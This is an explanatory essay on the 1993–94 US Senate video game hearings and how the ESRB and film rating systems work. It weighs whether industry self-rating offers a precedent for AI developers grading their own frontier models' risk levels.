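# The 1993 video game hearings and the ESRB as a precedent for industry self-rating of AI risks

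## Ratings, regulation and who does the rating

The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) gives video games their age ratings in the United States. The game industry founded it in 1994, after Senate hearings on violent games. Associations Now's *Four Ways Ratings Changed Videogames Forever* (2019) reports that Democratic senators Joe Lieberman of Connecticut and Herb Kohl of Wisconsin had threatened a regulatory plan. Congress never created the federal rating commission they had in mind, and the ESRB still rates games more than thirty years later.

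People now cite the episode in debates about AI because American AI policy has taken a similar turn. In September 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that the three companies plan to set up their own safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. They had first wanted a federally supervised body, which a Lawfare contributor had proposed in April. Days after that report, six large AI and chip companies signed a voluntary safety commitment at the White House. Duball wrote in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation for major AI developers.

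Industry self-regulation means rules that an industry writes and enforces itself, without a law requiring it to. Turner Lee (2024), in *Can social media companies engage in self-regulation?*, groups games with film and music as industries that adopted labels and ratings under public pressure, and recommends that social media companies do the same. A centre that promotes industry self-regulation helped pay for the paper. Turner Lee also describes how American broadcasters tried to regulate themselves in 1926 and failed, and Congress put the airwaves under a federal commission the next year. The broadcasters' later code, from 1929, had lost much of its reach by the 1980s, partly because of constitutional and antitrust challenges. The ESRB is therefore one of several outcomes of self-regulation, and a fairly good one from the industry's point of view.

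### A rating is not a regulation

A rating gives information about a product, while a regulation limits what a business may sell and to whom, with a legal penalty for violations. People discussing the ESRB often confuse the two because they can look the same in daily life.

In the United States, people act on the ESRB's video game ratings even though no regulation requires them to. A clerk who refuses to sell a fourteen-year-old a game rated Mature, the grade for players of 17 and over, is following the shop's own policy. Selling the game would break that policy but not the law. Lawmakers have very little room to change this, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that the First Amendment protects video games. According to ESRB's *Our History*, the ruling also means that the law may not restrict the sale of violent games. Games continued to carry the Mature label after the ruling.

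Other countries combine rating with regulation. In Australia and Singapore, a government body decides film ratings, and in some places the law requires cinemas to turn children away. The United States separates rating from regulation, but a rating system does not require this.

Ratings and regulation are also connected in practice, since an industry may adopt ratings to avoid regulation. In an interview for the Entertainment Software Association's *Safer Internet Day*, the ESRB's president, Patricia Vance, recalled being attracted to the job by the prospect of helping parents make informed choices and "helping to protect the industry from unnecessary regulation". The Entertainment Software Association is the game industry's trade association, and under an earlier name it founded the ESRB.

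### The maker, the industry body and the outsider

Three kinds of rater can assign a grade to a product, and much of the confusion about the ESRB comes from mixing them up.

The first possible rater is the product's maker, which can use its own judgement or answer a questionnaire. This is called self-rating. Sega introduced its own ratings before the ESRB existed. Developers of games sold only as downloads do something similar today. They fill in a questionnaire, an automated system turns their answers into a rating, and the ESRB can check and correct that rating after release. Takahashi, in *Game ratings board creates a no-cost service for putting content labels*, fairly accurately described an early form of this service as self-rating with oversight.

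AI developers also rate themselves when they assign their own models a risk level, a grade for how dangerous a model could be. Outsiders may test the model and supply evidence, but the company writes the scale and assigns the grade.

An industry-run rating body is founded and funded by an industry, and its staff, not the makers, assign the ratings. The ESRB fits this description when it rates boxed games. Its raters are not allowed to have ties to anyone in the game business, according to ESRB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the ESRB keeps their identities secret. In ESRB's *Part 6 A Conversation*, staff member Bill Garrity says even the publishers do not know the raters' names. These rules protect a rater from pressure by a particular publisher, but they do not make the organisation independent of publishers as a group.

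An outside rating comes from an organisation that the rated industry neither runs nor controls, such as Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families. Outside raters are not necessarily neutral, and readers of Common Sense Media's ratings should know that it also campaigns. Its *Comment on Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* attacked the AI industry's "relentless race for engagement" and defended the right of states to regulate the industry.

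A government body can also evaluate AI models from outside the industry without regulating it. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested advanced AI models for three years, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not seek to mandate requirements for developers. The institute hopes its advice will shape technical standards later.

The ESRB rates boxed games itself, though a common belief is that publishers rate their own games and the ESRB only approves the result. According to the ESRB's *Ratings Process*, the publisher fills in a questionnaire and sends a video of the game, including its most extreme content. At least three trained raters then recommend a rating, which the ESRB confirms. A publisher that dislikes the rating can change the game and submit it again, but it cannot choose the rating.

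The belief that publishers rate their own games probably survives because it is partly true. For download-only games, the developer's answers to a questionnaire produce the rating. For boxed games, raters outside the publisher decide the rating, but they depend on what the publisher shows them. An AI developer both supplies the evidence and decides its own model's risk level. The ESRB is therefore a precedent for letting AI companies grade their own models only in its use of the questionnaire, not in how it rates boxed games.

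### The film ratings of 1968

Hollywood adopted an industry-run rating body in 1968, before the game industry did. Kaufman (2026) recounts in *The Film Industry Needs an AI Rating System* that the studios were looking for a way out of the Hays Code, the film industry's own censorship rules. The Code required studios to change objectionable films, while ratings let them release those films and tell parents what was in them.

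Two trade associations set up the film rating system: the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, and the National Association of Theatre Owners, which represents cinemas. A division of the studios' association, the Classification and Rating Administration, rates the films. The Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020) sets out the division's procedures in detail.

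Every member of the rating board must be a parent with no other affiliation to the entertainment industry. Ordinary raters must have a child between five and fifteen when they join, may serve for up to seven years, and must leave once all their children have turned twenty-one. They watch the whole finished film, which ESRB raters cannot practically do with a game that may take fifty hours to play. Each rater fills in a preliminary ballot, the group discusses the film and agrees on a rating, and each rater then fills in a final ballot listing the content that led to it. There are five ratings, from G (all ages) to NC-17 (no one 17 or under). For every rating above G, the board adds a short phrase naming the kind of content that led to it.

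The board's task is to predict what most American parents would think of a film, not to measure harm. This explains the odd rule about the ages of the raters' children. The rules also forbid the board to judge a film's quality or social value.

Producers and distributors pay to have their films rated. The fee rises with what the film cost to make and with the submitting company's yearly income from distribution. The chairman of the studios' association appoints the head of the rating board, with the agreement of the president of the cinema owners' association. Members of the two associations have no part in rating individual films.

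No law makes cinemas follow the film rating system. Kotaku's *How Game and Movie Ratings Work* says enforcement is "purely voluntary and carries no force of law", and the Motion Picture Association's *MPA Advertising Handbook 2025* (2025) still calls the system voluntary. The most likely reason cinemas go along with it is that their association helped to found it and has a say in who runs it.

In the 1960s, studios could not easily release a film nationwide without offending some locality's idea of decency, according to an article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. A single national label solved this problem and was easier for everyone to accept. The supply of rated films is steady because the association's members must submit every film they intend for American cinemas. Other producers may release theirs without a rating.

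Kaufman, who has written about the film rating system since the 1990s, nevertheless calls it faulty, saying that it treats sex and violence wildly differently and unfairly burdens independent filmmakers. These complaints are about the criteria and the cost of compliance, and they would be familiar to small companies in any industry whose largest members set up the rating body.

Like the film system, the ESRB was founded by a trade association, uses anonymous raters from outside the industry, and assigns an age rating with a short description of content. Some AI proposals also start from the film system. The ProMarket article recommends a voluntary rating for AI products, with labels such as "child-safe", but it would give control to a council that includes consumer advocates and state regulators, which Hollywood never did.

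### Frontier models and how developers grade them

The comparison uses four terms from AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. For example, a tester might ask the model to break into a practice computer system and record how far it gets. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. The risk level is a model's grade under the framework, together with the safeguards that grade requires. If evaluations suggested that a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, a framework might place it at a higher level, and the company would then have to filter dangerous requests more strictly or guard the model better against theft.

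Outside bodies may also run such tests. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that companies share their models with a new standards body up to 30 days before release, to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and "deception" capabilities, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The US government has begun work on its own test. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a presidential order gave a group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold. This would be a fully outside grade, though a classified test is of little use to customers.

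A risk level also has a different audience from an age rating. Parents use a rating such as "Mature" to decide whether to buy a game. Hardly anyone chooses an AI model by its risk level, which mainly determines the precautions the company requires of itself.

### Three features to compare

Whether the game rating system can serve as a model for AI depends on three of its features. One is the rating criteria, which set out what raters look for and how they turn it into a rating. Film and game raters both consider the type of content, how a work presents it and how much of it there is. Raters can see all of this on a screen, whereas a dangerous AI capability may appear only when someone finds the right way to prompt for it.

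Gatekeepers can also enforce a rating system. A gatekeeper is a business that can keep a product from its customers, such as a shop, a console maker, an app store or a cloud provider. The ESRB describes its system as voluntary but says that every console maker requires a rating, so a publisher that wants to sell console games has to get one.

The last is the separation of rating from regulation, under which the government neither assigns ratings nor punishes anyone for ignoring them. How far that separation could apply to AI is in dispute. In *Comments of the Ent. Software Assn. on the OSTP RFI* (2025), a submission to the White House science office, the Entertainment Software Association argued that self-regulation suits low-risk uses of AI, but it recommended narrow regulation for high-risk uses, where irresponsible conduct could seriously endanger safety or privacy. It counted video games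 among the low-risk uses, a classification in which it had an obvious interest.

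## The Senate hearings of 1993 and 1994

### Mortal Kombat, Night Trap and Sega's ratings

The senators who took up video games in 1993 did not regard them as low-risk. Their interest began with Mortal Kombat, an arcade fighting game with digitised images of real actors. The winner could finish off the loser by ripping out his heart or pulling off his head with the spine still attached. Acclaim published the game for home consoles on 13 September 1993 and spent $10 million on television advertising, according to *Mortal Kombat*, an excerpt from a history of video games (Donovan, 2010). Senator Lieberman heard about the game from his chief of staff, whose nine-year-old son wanted a copy.

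Nintendo and Sega, which dominated the console market, handled the game differently. Nintendo made Acclaim remove the blood and the killings. Sega left them in, although players had to enter a simple code to see them, according to Vice (2016). Sega's version sold far better. *Prologue and Part 1* of an oral history that the ESRB commissioned (Harris, 2019) quotes Tom Kalinske, then president of Sega of America, who thought Sega had outsold Nintendo five to one. Most of the people Harris interviewed helped build the rating system, so they tend to remember it fondly.

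Night Trap, the other game that upset the senators, had sold poorly until they drew attention to it. It used filmed scenes, and the player set traps to protect a group of young women from vampires. A player who failed saw a woman in a nightgown dragged away and drained of blood. One senator later described the game as an effort to trap and kill women, although the player's goal was to protect them.

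Sega had begun rating its games in June 1993 as GA for general audiences, MA-13 for players thirteen and over, or MA-17 for adults. Sega created the council that assigned the ratings and paid its members a small fee per game, but the members were outside experts in fields such as psychology and education. This made the system a little more independent than pure self-rating, though it covered only games for Sega's machines. The council rated Mortal Kombat MA-13 and Night Trap MA-17, but Night Trap had by then been in shops for most of a year without a rating.

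Sega wanted other companies to adopt its rating system. Late in 1993 Kalinske wrote to Nintendo's American president, Minoru Arakawa, and urged him to use it or something similar. Kalinske also suggested that friendly legislators could get the two companies an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The letter did not persuade Nintendo, where many people felt that Sega had caused the trouble and was now involving them in it.

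### The hearing of 9 December 1993

Lieberman announced the hearing at a press conference on 1 December. Sega of America (1993) replied the same day with a statement that praised his intentions and asked Congress to let a private rating system become established. The company said that more than 40 percent of its software users were over eighteen and that more than 90 percent of its games had the GA rating.

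*Rating video games*, the U.S. Senate's official record, covers hearings on 9 December 1993, 4 March 1994 and 29 July 1994. Two subcommittees, one chaired by Kohl and the other by Lieberman, held the hearings jointly. Byron Dorgan, a Democrat from North Dakota, joined them for the first. An hour before it started, a coalition of 140 manufacturers and distributors promised a voluntary rating system, according to *Vid-Game Promises Doubted* (1993), an Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times.

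The promise did not satisfy Lieberman. *The Ratings Game, Part 2* (Maher, 2021) includes a transcript, edited for concision, in which he calls a rating system "the very least" the industry could do. He wanted companies to stop making the worst games. He also wanted to know who would assign the ratings and whether every manufacturer would take part. He wanted manufacturers to penalise shops that sold games to children below the rated age, and he worried that publishers would use a violent rating as a selling point. One publisher had already done so, in an advertisement boasting that Splatterhouse 3 was the kind of game rating systems were invented for.

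Speaking for Nintendo, Howard Lincoln said the company had screened games since 1985, using a security chip to control what ran on its consoles, and had applied its content rules to more than 1,200 games. Nintendo had cut the violence from Mortal Kombat knowing this would cost it sales, and thousands of young players had complained. Lincoln accepted the idea of ratings but said they would not make games less violent.

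Bill White, who had left Nintendo for Sega less than six months earlier, argued that games were no longer just for children. He said the average user of Sega's main console was almost nineteen. In his view, Sega's ratings gave parents the information they needed, and adults could make their own choices.

Lincoln called it nonsense that Night Trap was only for adults. He said that small children had bought the game at Toys "R" Us when it had no rating, and that Sega had adopted ratings only when it "started getting heat". Lincoln was right that the game had been unrated, but Sega had introduced its rating system months before the senators took an interest. White answered that Nintendo's rules still allowed a lot of violence and that its games carried no ratings to warn parents. He showed a tape of violent Nintendo games and pointed out that Nintendo also sold a toy gun for its console.

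Lieberman sided with Lincoln, telling him that Nintendo had been "a damn sight better than the competition". Nintendo had worked for this support. Perrin Kaplan, a former Nintendo executive who helped prepare its testimony, told Vice that the company had invited Lieberman to visit months earlier and had leaked Night Trap to journalists to draw attention away from itself. Lincoln's pledge that Night Trap would never appear on a Nintendo system was easy to make because, as Maher points out, Nintendo had no CD drive that could have run it.

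Kohl asked both men whether they could guarantee that children would not see games meant for adults, and both said no. He then told the industry he hoped it would take away from the hearing that "if you don't do something about it, we will."

The senators paid almost no attention to computer games, which made up about a tenth of the market, though some were at least as violent as Mortal Kombat. Ileen Rosenthal of the Software Publishers Association, which represented computer game makers, had to answer only one yes-or-no question. About eight hours after the hearing ended, the small company id Software released Doom, a shooting game that became far more notorious than Night Trap.

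### The evidence of harm

The witnesses who thought violent games harmed children had little research on games to support them, and some of them said so. Parker Page, who ran an advocacy group concerned with children's television, called the research on television violence conclusive but said the case against games was "not nearly so clear-cut". Researchers had published only a handful of studies in ten years, and the few experiments used crude, cartoon-like games from the early 1980s. Several had found that children were more aggressive shortly after playing a violent game. Page thought the research on games would need more than a hundred studies to be as definitive as the research on television.

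Eugene Provenzo, a professor of education at the University of Miami, had examined 47 popular games and found that 40 had violence as their main theme. In thirteen of them, the player had to rescue a kidnapped woman. He had counted what the games contained, not measured how they affected the children who played them. He admitted that nobody yet knew the effects of a game like Night Trap, but said "we can make some guesses".

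The senators were more certain than their experts that video games harmed children. Dorgan compared people who saw no evidence of harm to those who still denied that cigarettes cause cancer. Kohl argued that games clearly could harm children, because otherwise the industry would not be willing to rate them. This was a poor argument, since the industry was afraid of the senators and so had a reason to offer ratings whether or not games did any harm.

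The hearing also took place when Americans had good reason to worry about violence. The murder rate in 1993 was just under one per 10,000 people, after more than a decade of rising violent crime. Violent crime began a long fall the following year, while games kept becoming more realistic. This does not fit the fears of 1993 very well, though it does not prove games harmless, because many other things affect crime. Donovan cites a 2008 review for the British government that still found the evidence inconclusive.

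The weak evidence of harm mattered less because the senators were asking for labels. A parent may want to know that a game shows a decapitation even if seeing it does a child no lasting harm.

### The Video Game Rating Act of 1994

Lieberman introduced his bill on 3 February 1994, with Kohl and Dorgan as cosponsors. The U.S. Senate's *Video Game Rating Act of 1994* (1994), S. 1823, would have created an Interactive Entertainment Rating Commission in the executive branch. The president would appoint its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three could belong to one party. The commission would charge a user fee to reimburse the government for the commission's costs.

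For a year after the bill became law, the commission would work with the industry on a voluntary system for telling buyers what games contained. It would then judge whether the system adequately warned buyers of violence and sexual content, and from that point it could also issue regulations requiring manufacturers and sellers to provide such information. If it found the system adequate, it would report this to the president and close 90 days later. Otherwise it would close on 31 December 1996. If Congress had passed the bill in mid-1994, the commission could have used its regulatory power for about eighteen months.

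The bill gave the commission modest powers. The commission could not ban a game or forbid its sale to children, and the bill set no penalties. Some later accounts overstate the plan. Maher's *The Ratings Game, Part 3* (2021), for instance, describes the commission as a temporary body that would found a permanent one, but the bill contains no such provision.

The bill included the antitrust exemption that Kalinske had mentioned to Nintendo. The exemption would have let companies in the industry meet and agree on voluntary guidelines for informing buyers about sex and violence, but it did not cover any agreement that resulted in a boycott. This exception was significant because a rating system is strongest when console makers and shops refuse unrated games, and a joint agreement to refuse them could look very much like a boycott. Congress never passed the bill, so the industry built its system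 without the exemption.

Representative Tom Lantos, a California Democrat, introduced a matching bill in the House. It had 19 cosponsors, including four Republicans, and its last major action was on 24 May 1994, according to ProPublica's *H.R.3785*.

### A trade association and a rating board

The industry had started to organise before Lieberman introduced the bill. In January 1994 the Software Publishers Association held a meeting on ratings at a trade show in Las Vegas. The association brought 30 pages of issues for companies to consider and expected agreement to take several months, the Associated Press reported in the Roanoke Times (1994). Some participants shouted about censorship and wanted to call the senators' bluff because they doubted that a rating law would be constitutional. Arthur Pober, the educational psychologist who ran Sega's rating council, recalled telling them that if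 they could not unite behind closed doors, they certainly could not face the press.

Jack Heistand, a senior vice president at the publisher Electronic Arts, thought the software association was the wrong group for the job. According to Harris's *Part 2* (2019), he arranged a secret meeting of the largest game companies within a couple of hours. Five console makers (Sega, Nintendo, Atari, Philips and 3DO) attended, along with Acclaim and Electronic Arts. None of the console makers would accept a rival as chairman, so Heistand took the role.

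Sega offered the committee its existing rating system, but Nintendo would not adopt anything that Sega had created. The Motion Picture Association also offered to rate games. This amazed Kalinske, because a year earlier the association had threatened to sue Sega for using ratings that resembled its own. In Harris's *Part 3* (2019), Heistand says he saw a possible conflict of interest, because film studios ran the association and competed with games for people's time. The committee decided to build a new system and chose Pober, who had run Sega's ratings, to design and run it. Nintendo accepted him.

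Heistand reported to the senators on 4 March. He said his committee's seven companies made up more than 60 percent of the market and would put ratings on all new games released after 31 October. He expected more than 2,500 games a year, about four times as many titles as the film association rated. Walmart had already agreed to stock only rated games. Kohl told Heistand, "I think you're doing great." The mood was much friendlier than in December, partly because Sega had withdrawn Night Trap in January and did not send White back.

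In April 1994 the companies founded a trade association, the Interactive Digital Software Association, now called the Entertainment Software Association. They also wanted one because the Software Publishers Association cared more about business software, and the organisers of the Consumer Electronics Show had once put game companies in a leaking tent. The new association planned its own trade show, which could also help to pay for the rating board.

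On 29 July Heistand presented the finished plan for the ESRB, with five age categories and short descriptions of content. The association had spent more than $1 million on it and would charge publishers $500 per game, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Video Game Makers Unveil Consumer Rating System* (1994). Industry officials expected 40 percent of the games sold that Christmas to carry a rating, and nearly all of those sold the following autumn. Supermarket News' *Rating system gets 2 senators votes* reports that Lieberman called the day a turning point and promised to drop his bill once the ratings were in use. The senators were less pleased with the Software Publishers Association, which presented a rival questionnaire-based system for computer games. The publishers' group did not want its members to answer to a body controlled by companies with competing machines.

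The ESRB began rating games on 16 September 1994, a little over nine months after the first hearing. Don James, who represented Nintendo in the negotiations, says in Harris's *Part 4* (2020) that the government's threat "just ebbed away" and that he does not remember the government formally ending it.

### Why the threat worked

A threat of statute gives an industry a reason to regulate itself when

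(p₀ − p₁) × C > S

Here p₀ is the probability of a statute if the industry does nothing, and p₁ is the probability if it regulates itself. C is what the statute would cost the industry, and S is the cost of self-regulation.

Suppose there are ten equal firms, and a statute would cost each of them $20 million, or $200 million in all. If they do nothing, the chance of a statute is 50 percent. If they all join a rating system, the chance falls to 10 percent, and each firm pays $3 million. The system would reduce the expected cost of a statute by $80 million (40 percent of $200 million) and cost $30 million, so the industry should adopt it.

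The calculation is different for a single firm deciding whether to join. If the other nine join, legislators will probably be nearly as satisfied as they would be with all ten, so suppose the chance of a statute is 12 percent. All the figures here are invented.

| Situation | Chance of a statute | Expected cost of the statute, per firm | Cost of ratings, per firm | Total per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
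| No firm joins | 50% | $10.0 million | $0 | $10.0 million |
| All ten join | 10% | $2.0 million | $3.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Nine join: each member | 12% | $2.4 million | $3.0 million | $5.4 million |
| Nine join: the holdout | 12% | $2.4 million | $0 | $2.4 million |

The holdout pays $2.4 million instead of $5 million, because the other nine firms have paid for most of its protection. Every firm can work this out, and if they all stay out, each faces an expected cost of $10 million. A threat serious enough to make self-regulation worthwhile for the industry may therefore still fail to produce it.

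The game industry's concentration helped to solve this problem. Kohl said at the first hearing that Nintendo and Sega controlled 90 percent of the market, so a system without either of them would not have satisfied anyone. If the chance of a statute stayed at 40 percent whenever one very large firm refused to join, that firm would then expect to lose $8 million by staying out and $5 million by joining, so it would join out of self-interest. Nintendo was roughly in this position. It had ignored Pober's warnings and Kalinske's letter, and it accepted an industry-wide system only on the day of the hearing.

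The console makers could also punish holdouts. Publishers needed a licence from a console's maker to release games for it, and Maher writes that the companies in Heistand's group knew they could use this to force publishers to get ratings. If losing the licence costs a holdout $10 million in sales, staying out costs $12.4 million in total, and joining is cheaper.

Computer games are a useful comparison because their makers needed no licence. They were also a small part of the market. Lieberman's staff estimated their share at 6 percent, though Maher's figures are higher. Some publishers used the ESRB, others used the questionnaire system, and many put no rating on their games. The senators called no more hearings. In effect, the makers of unrated computer games benefited from the console companies' work without contributing to it, as the illustration would predict.

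The companies that thought the senators were bluffing and wanted to resist them were disputing the value of p₀, the initial chance of a statute. If it had been only 15 percent, lowering it to 10 percent would have saved an expected $10 million, and spending $30 million on ratings would have been a mistake. They may have been right about the odds, since the House bill did not advance after May. But companies had to decide in January, after a hearing that many considered disastrous. Douglas Lowenstein, an adviser to Electronic Arts who became the trade association's first president, remembered "a real threat of government regulation".

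The senators also helped by giving the industry a way to avoid regulation. Lieberman promised to withdraw the bill if the industry acted, and the bill itself would have closed the commission once voluntary standards were good enough. If the senators had kept pushing for a statute no matter what the industry did, p₁ would have been as high as p₀ and the industry would have gained nothing from ratings.

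A threat also helps legislators because nobody can easily challenge it in court. Robert Peck, a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union, complained that the ratings had "the government's fingerprints all over them" and predicted that a producer would sue and win. That did not happen. Whatever the ESRB's merits, it is a little uncomfortable that senators could use a threat to get a rating system they might not have been able to require by law.

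State officials and retailers also put pressure on the industry. California's attorney general had asked companies in November 1993 to stop selling games that taught children to "demean and destroy", and state legislators were introducing their own bills. A week after the first hearing, Toys "R" Us removed Night Trap from all 581 of its American stores, according to The Independent. A publisher might fear losing its biggest shops more than it feared a federal label. Still, Donovan says the toy chains dropped the game because of the hearings, so their decision was partly an effect of the senators' campaign. Sega is better evidence that the threat of federal action does not explain everything. It had adopted ratings early because it wanted to sell games to adults, and would probably have kept them without any hearing. The threat most clearly changed the position of Nintendo, without which an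 industry-wide system was impossible.

### Violent games after the ratings

Lieberman had hoped the hearings would make video games less violent, and in that respect they failed. Night Trap sold 50,000 copies a week at the height of the controversy. Strata, an arcade company that the senators had criticised, soon released an even bloodier fighting game with a hidden character who had Lieberman's head.

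Nintendo also changed its policy. Mortal Kombat II came out for home consoles in September 1994, before ESRB labels had reached the shops, and this time Nintendo allowed all the blood and killings. It put its own warning on the box, saying the game was unsuitable for anyone under seventeen. Nintendo's Lincoln had warned at the first hearing that ratings might lead to "an open season on more violent games", and Nintendo was among the first companies to release one under the new approach.

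Donovan concludes that the hearings made violent games safer to produce. A publisher accused of selling violence to children could now point to a label saying the game was for adults. Maher reaches a similar view, and it seems basically right, but the ratings were probably not the main reason Nintendo allowed blood in the sequel to Mortal Kombat. The company had lost badly to Sega over the first game, a loss James called "a big learning experience", so it had a strong commercial reason to allow it. The warning label made the decision easier to defend.

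The bill had a narrower aim than Lieberman's speeches. Its stated purpose was to give parents information about games, which the industry agreed to provide without a statute. Nintendo's content rules had worked much like Hollywood's Hays Code, and they too loosened once labels could partly replace them.

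## How the ESRB decides a rating

The ESRB has used the same basic procedure since 1994. Its raters judge a boxed game from a questionnaire and video that the publisher submits, and nobody has to play the game before it gets a rating.

### What the publisher submits

The ESRB calls its questionnaire for boxed games the Long Form. Rocco Buffalino, who manages submissions, told Harris (2020, *Part 6*) that a publisher might call it "onerous". The publisher writes essay-like answers about violence, sex, language, gambling and similar content, and explains the context, what the game rewards and how much control the player has. Many publishers add scripts and lyric sheets, according to an ESRB page from 2011. Publishers must also disclose "locked-out" content, which remains in the game's code but is normally inaccessible to players.

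The video must show typical play and what leads up to the most extreme scenes. "We don't want to just see a decapitation montage," Buffalino said. Staff check the video against the written answers and sometimes play an unfinished version of the game.

This process depends heavily on the publisher's honesty. *The Ratings Game, Part 3* recounts a concern raised in the magazine Game Developer as early as 1997 that unscrupulous publishers would leave their worst scenes off the tape. The ESRB relies on fines of up to $1 million to deter concealment.

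### How the raters reach a rating

Jack Heistand, who led the industry's committee in 1994, described an ideal panel as a retired school principal, a full-time mother of two and a law student. The ESRB has continued to choose ordinary adults as raters. In *Testimony of ESRB President Patricia Vance* (2006), Vance told a House subcommittee that raters did not have to be gamers, because a panel of gamers would judge content differently from the public. Most raters had experience with children, and all of them then worked part-time, for at most one session of two or three hours a week. When Harris interviewed the staff, the ESRB had two full-time raters and about five part-timers.

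The ESRB has few raters for its workload. Game Developer's *This Game Is Not Yet Rated* describes six raters who could get through 150 games a month before the holidays. With three raters on each game, each rater would have to watch about 75 submissions a month, or three or four every working day.

The raters watch the video without talking to each other, and each writes down a "pre-rating". They then discuss the game and write down a "post-rating". Bill Garrity, the head of ratings, said the pre-rating makes raters take a position before they are tempted to agree with their colleagues.

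One rater, acting as foreman, explains the result to Garrity and to James Chang, who tracks how the ESRB has rated similar games. Garrity gave the example of a Second World War shooter with minimal blood. If the ESRB has rated such games Teen for twelve years and the raters now want Mature, Chang asks what is different about this one. The ESRB calls this a parity review. Staff can overrule the raters, though Garrity said they very rarely do.

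Keeping the raters' identities secret protects only part of the decision, because publishers know the ESRB staff, who help them complete the Long Form and set the final rating. Past ratings probably restrain the staff more than secrecy does, since competitors would notice if a publisher's game got an unusually lenient rating.

### Appeals and checks after release

A publisher that does not want to change its game to get a milder rating can appeal. The 2011 page describes an Appeals Board of "publishers, retailers and other professionals". Companies that sell games may therefore judge whether another company's rating was too strict, which is hard to reconcile with the ESRB's efforts to keep its raters separate from the industry.

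The original 1994 plan included a final audit of every game a week before release. By 2006 the ESRB was instead testing a selection of games after release, some of them chosen at random. In 2026 Vance told the ESA, the trade association, that the ESRB now tests all boxed games after release and regularly retests games that publishers keep updating. Garrity said the usual test takes four or five hours, at most a tenth of a fifty-hour game.

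### The criteria

ESRB's *Ratings Guide* publishes a short definition of each rating category. The table condenses what games in each category may contain.

| Rating category | Violence and blood | Sexual content | Language | Gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Minimal cartoon, fantasy or mild violence | – | Infrequent mild language | – |
| Everyone 10+ | More cartoon, fantasy or mild violence | Minimal suggestive themes | Mild language | – |
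| Teen | Violence, minimal blood | Suggestive themes | Infrequent strong language | Simulated |
| Mature 17+ | Intense violence, blood and gore | Sexual content | Strong language | – |
| Adults Only 18+ | Prolonged scenes of intense violence | Graphic sexual content | – | With real currency |

The boundaries depend on words such as "minimal", "infrequent" and "intense", which the guide does not define numerically. The ESRB chose this vagueness. According to Vance, parents surveyed when the industry designed the system wanted the rating to reflect a game's overall content and objective rather than a count of objectionable incidents. Raters consider context, realism, frequency, intensity, the reward system and the player's degree of control, but the ESRB publishes no formula for combining them. A publisher can usually guess its game's rating correctly from the definitions and the ratings of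 similar games, but it cannot calculate the rating in advance.

Content descriptors are short phrases that accompany the rating category. The ESRB began with 17 and now uses more than 30. Several early descriptors, listed in Supermarket News' *How Games Are Rated* in 1994, separated "animated" from "realistic" violence, which made more sense when few games looked realistic. The current guide defines "Blood" as depictions of blood, while "Blood and Gore" can also cover mutilated body parts.

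The ESRB applies content descriptors relative to a game's rating category and does not intend them to list everything in the game. Vance gave the example of a character smoking a cigarette in a violent Mature game. The box might not mention tobacco, because parents considering that game would have bigger concerns. The same cigarette could matter more in a game for young children.

Since 2008 the ESRB has also published rating summaries for many boxed games. A summary gives examples of scenes and explains their context, so it reveals much more about the raters' reasoning than the label does. It appears on the ESRB's website and app but not on the box.

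### Oblivion, rated twice

The ESRB rated The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion, a 2006 fantasy role-playing game, twice in a short time, which makes it a useful case. The game predates the ESRB's rating summaries, but Vance explained the decision in her testimony.

The raters first gave the game a Teen rating, based on what its co-publisher, Bethesda Softworks, had submitted. After release, the ESRB found more extreme blood and gore in the game than the submission had shown, as well as undisclosed locked-out content, and changed the rating to Mature.

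Under the published definitions, a Teen game may contain violence and minimal blood, while "blood and gore" belongs to Mature. The game's setting, rewards for fighting and player control were the same under both ratings. Vance said the main reason for the new rating was that the content was more intense and detailed than Bethesda had disclosed. More of one kind of content was therefore enough to move the game up a category, even though its violence took place in a fantasy world.

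The case also shows that raters need complete information. They reached the wrong rating because the material they reviewed was incomplete, and nothing in Vance's account suggests that they applied the criteria badly.

### The Recreational Software Advisory Council

In 1994, the Software Publishers Association set up the computer game industry's rival system, the Recreational Software Advisory Council (RSAC), which tried to leave less to judgement. Developers filled in a detailed questionnaire instead of submitting a video to a panel of viewers, and their answers produced separate scores from zero to four for violence, sex and profanity. Boxes displayed the scores as thermometers, according to the *Recreational Software Advisory Council* entry in Memory Alpha, a Star Trek fan encyclopedia. The RSAC did not recommend ages.

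According to Supermarket News, the software association said the council would review the questionnaires and operate independently. But this was in substance self-rating administered by an industry body, since the council's founding president was the general counsel of the game publisher LucasArts and developers supplied its information.

The RSAC demonstrated its method on Doom at a press conference, and the game's score of only three out of four for violence surprised even sympathetic journalists. The council's representatives explained that the violence was not "gratuitous" because the monsters were trying to kill the player. The rating still depended on judgement, which the questionnaire's designers had exercised beforehand when they decided that killing an attacker should score lower. No one who watched the game could correct the result.

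The two systems were designed differently largely because their markets differed. Computer game makers didn't need a licence from a console maker, so nobody could require them to submit a tape. Many were also small companies, and Mark Traphagen of the software association told the senators that making a video would be too great a technical burden for them. *The Ratings Game, Part 3* finds this dubious, which is reasonable because a company that can make a game can usually record it.

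Computer game makers also had older customers and resented the idea that their products were toys. Johnny Wilson, the editor of the magazine Computer Gaming World, predicted that an outside panel would judge every game by whether it was good for children, and that family shops would then refuse to stock many of them. He called age ratings "patronizing". At Lieberman's hearing, however, Traphagen conceded that he did not believe there was any advantage to leaving ages out.

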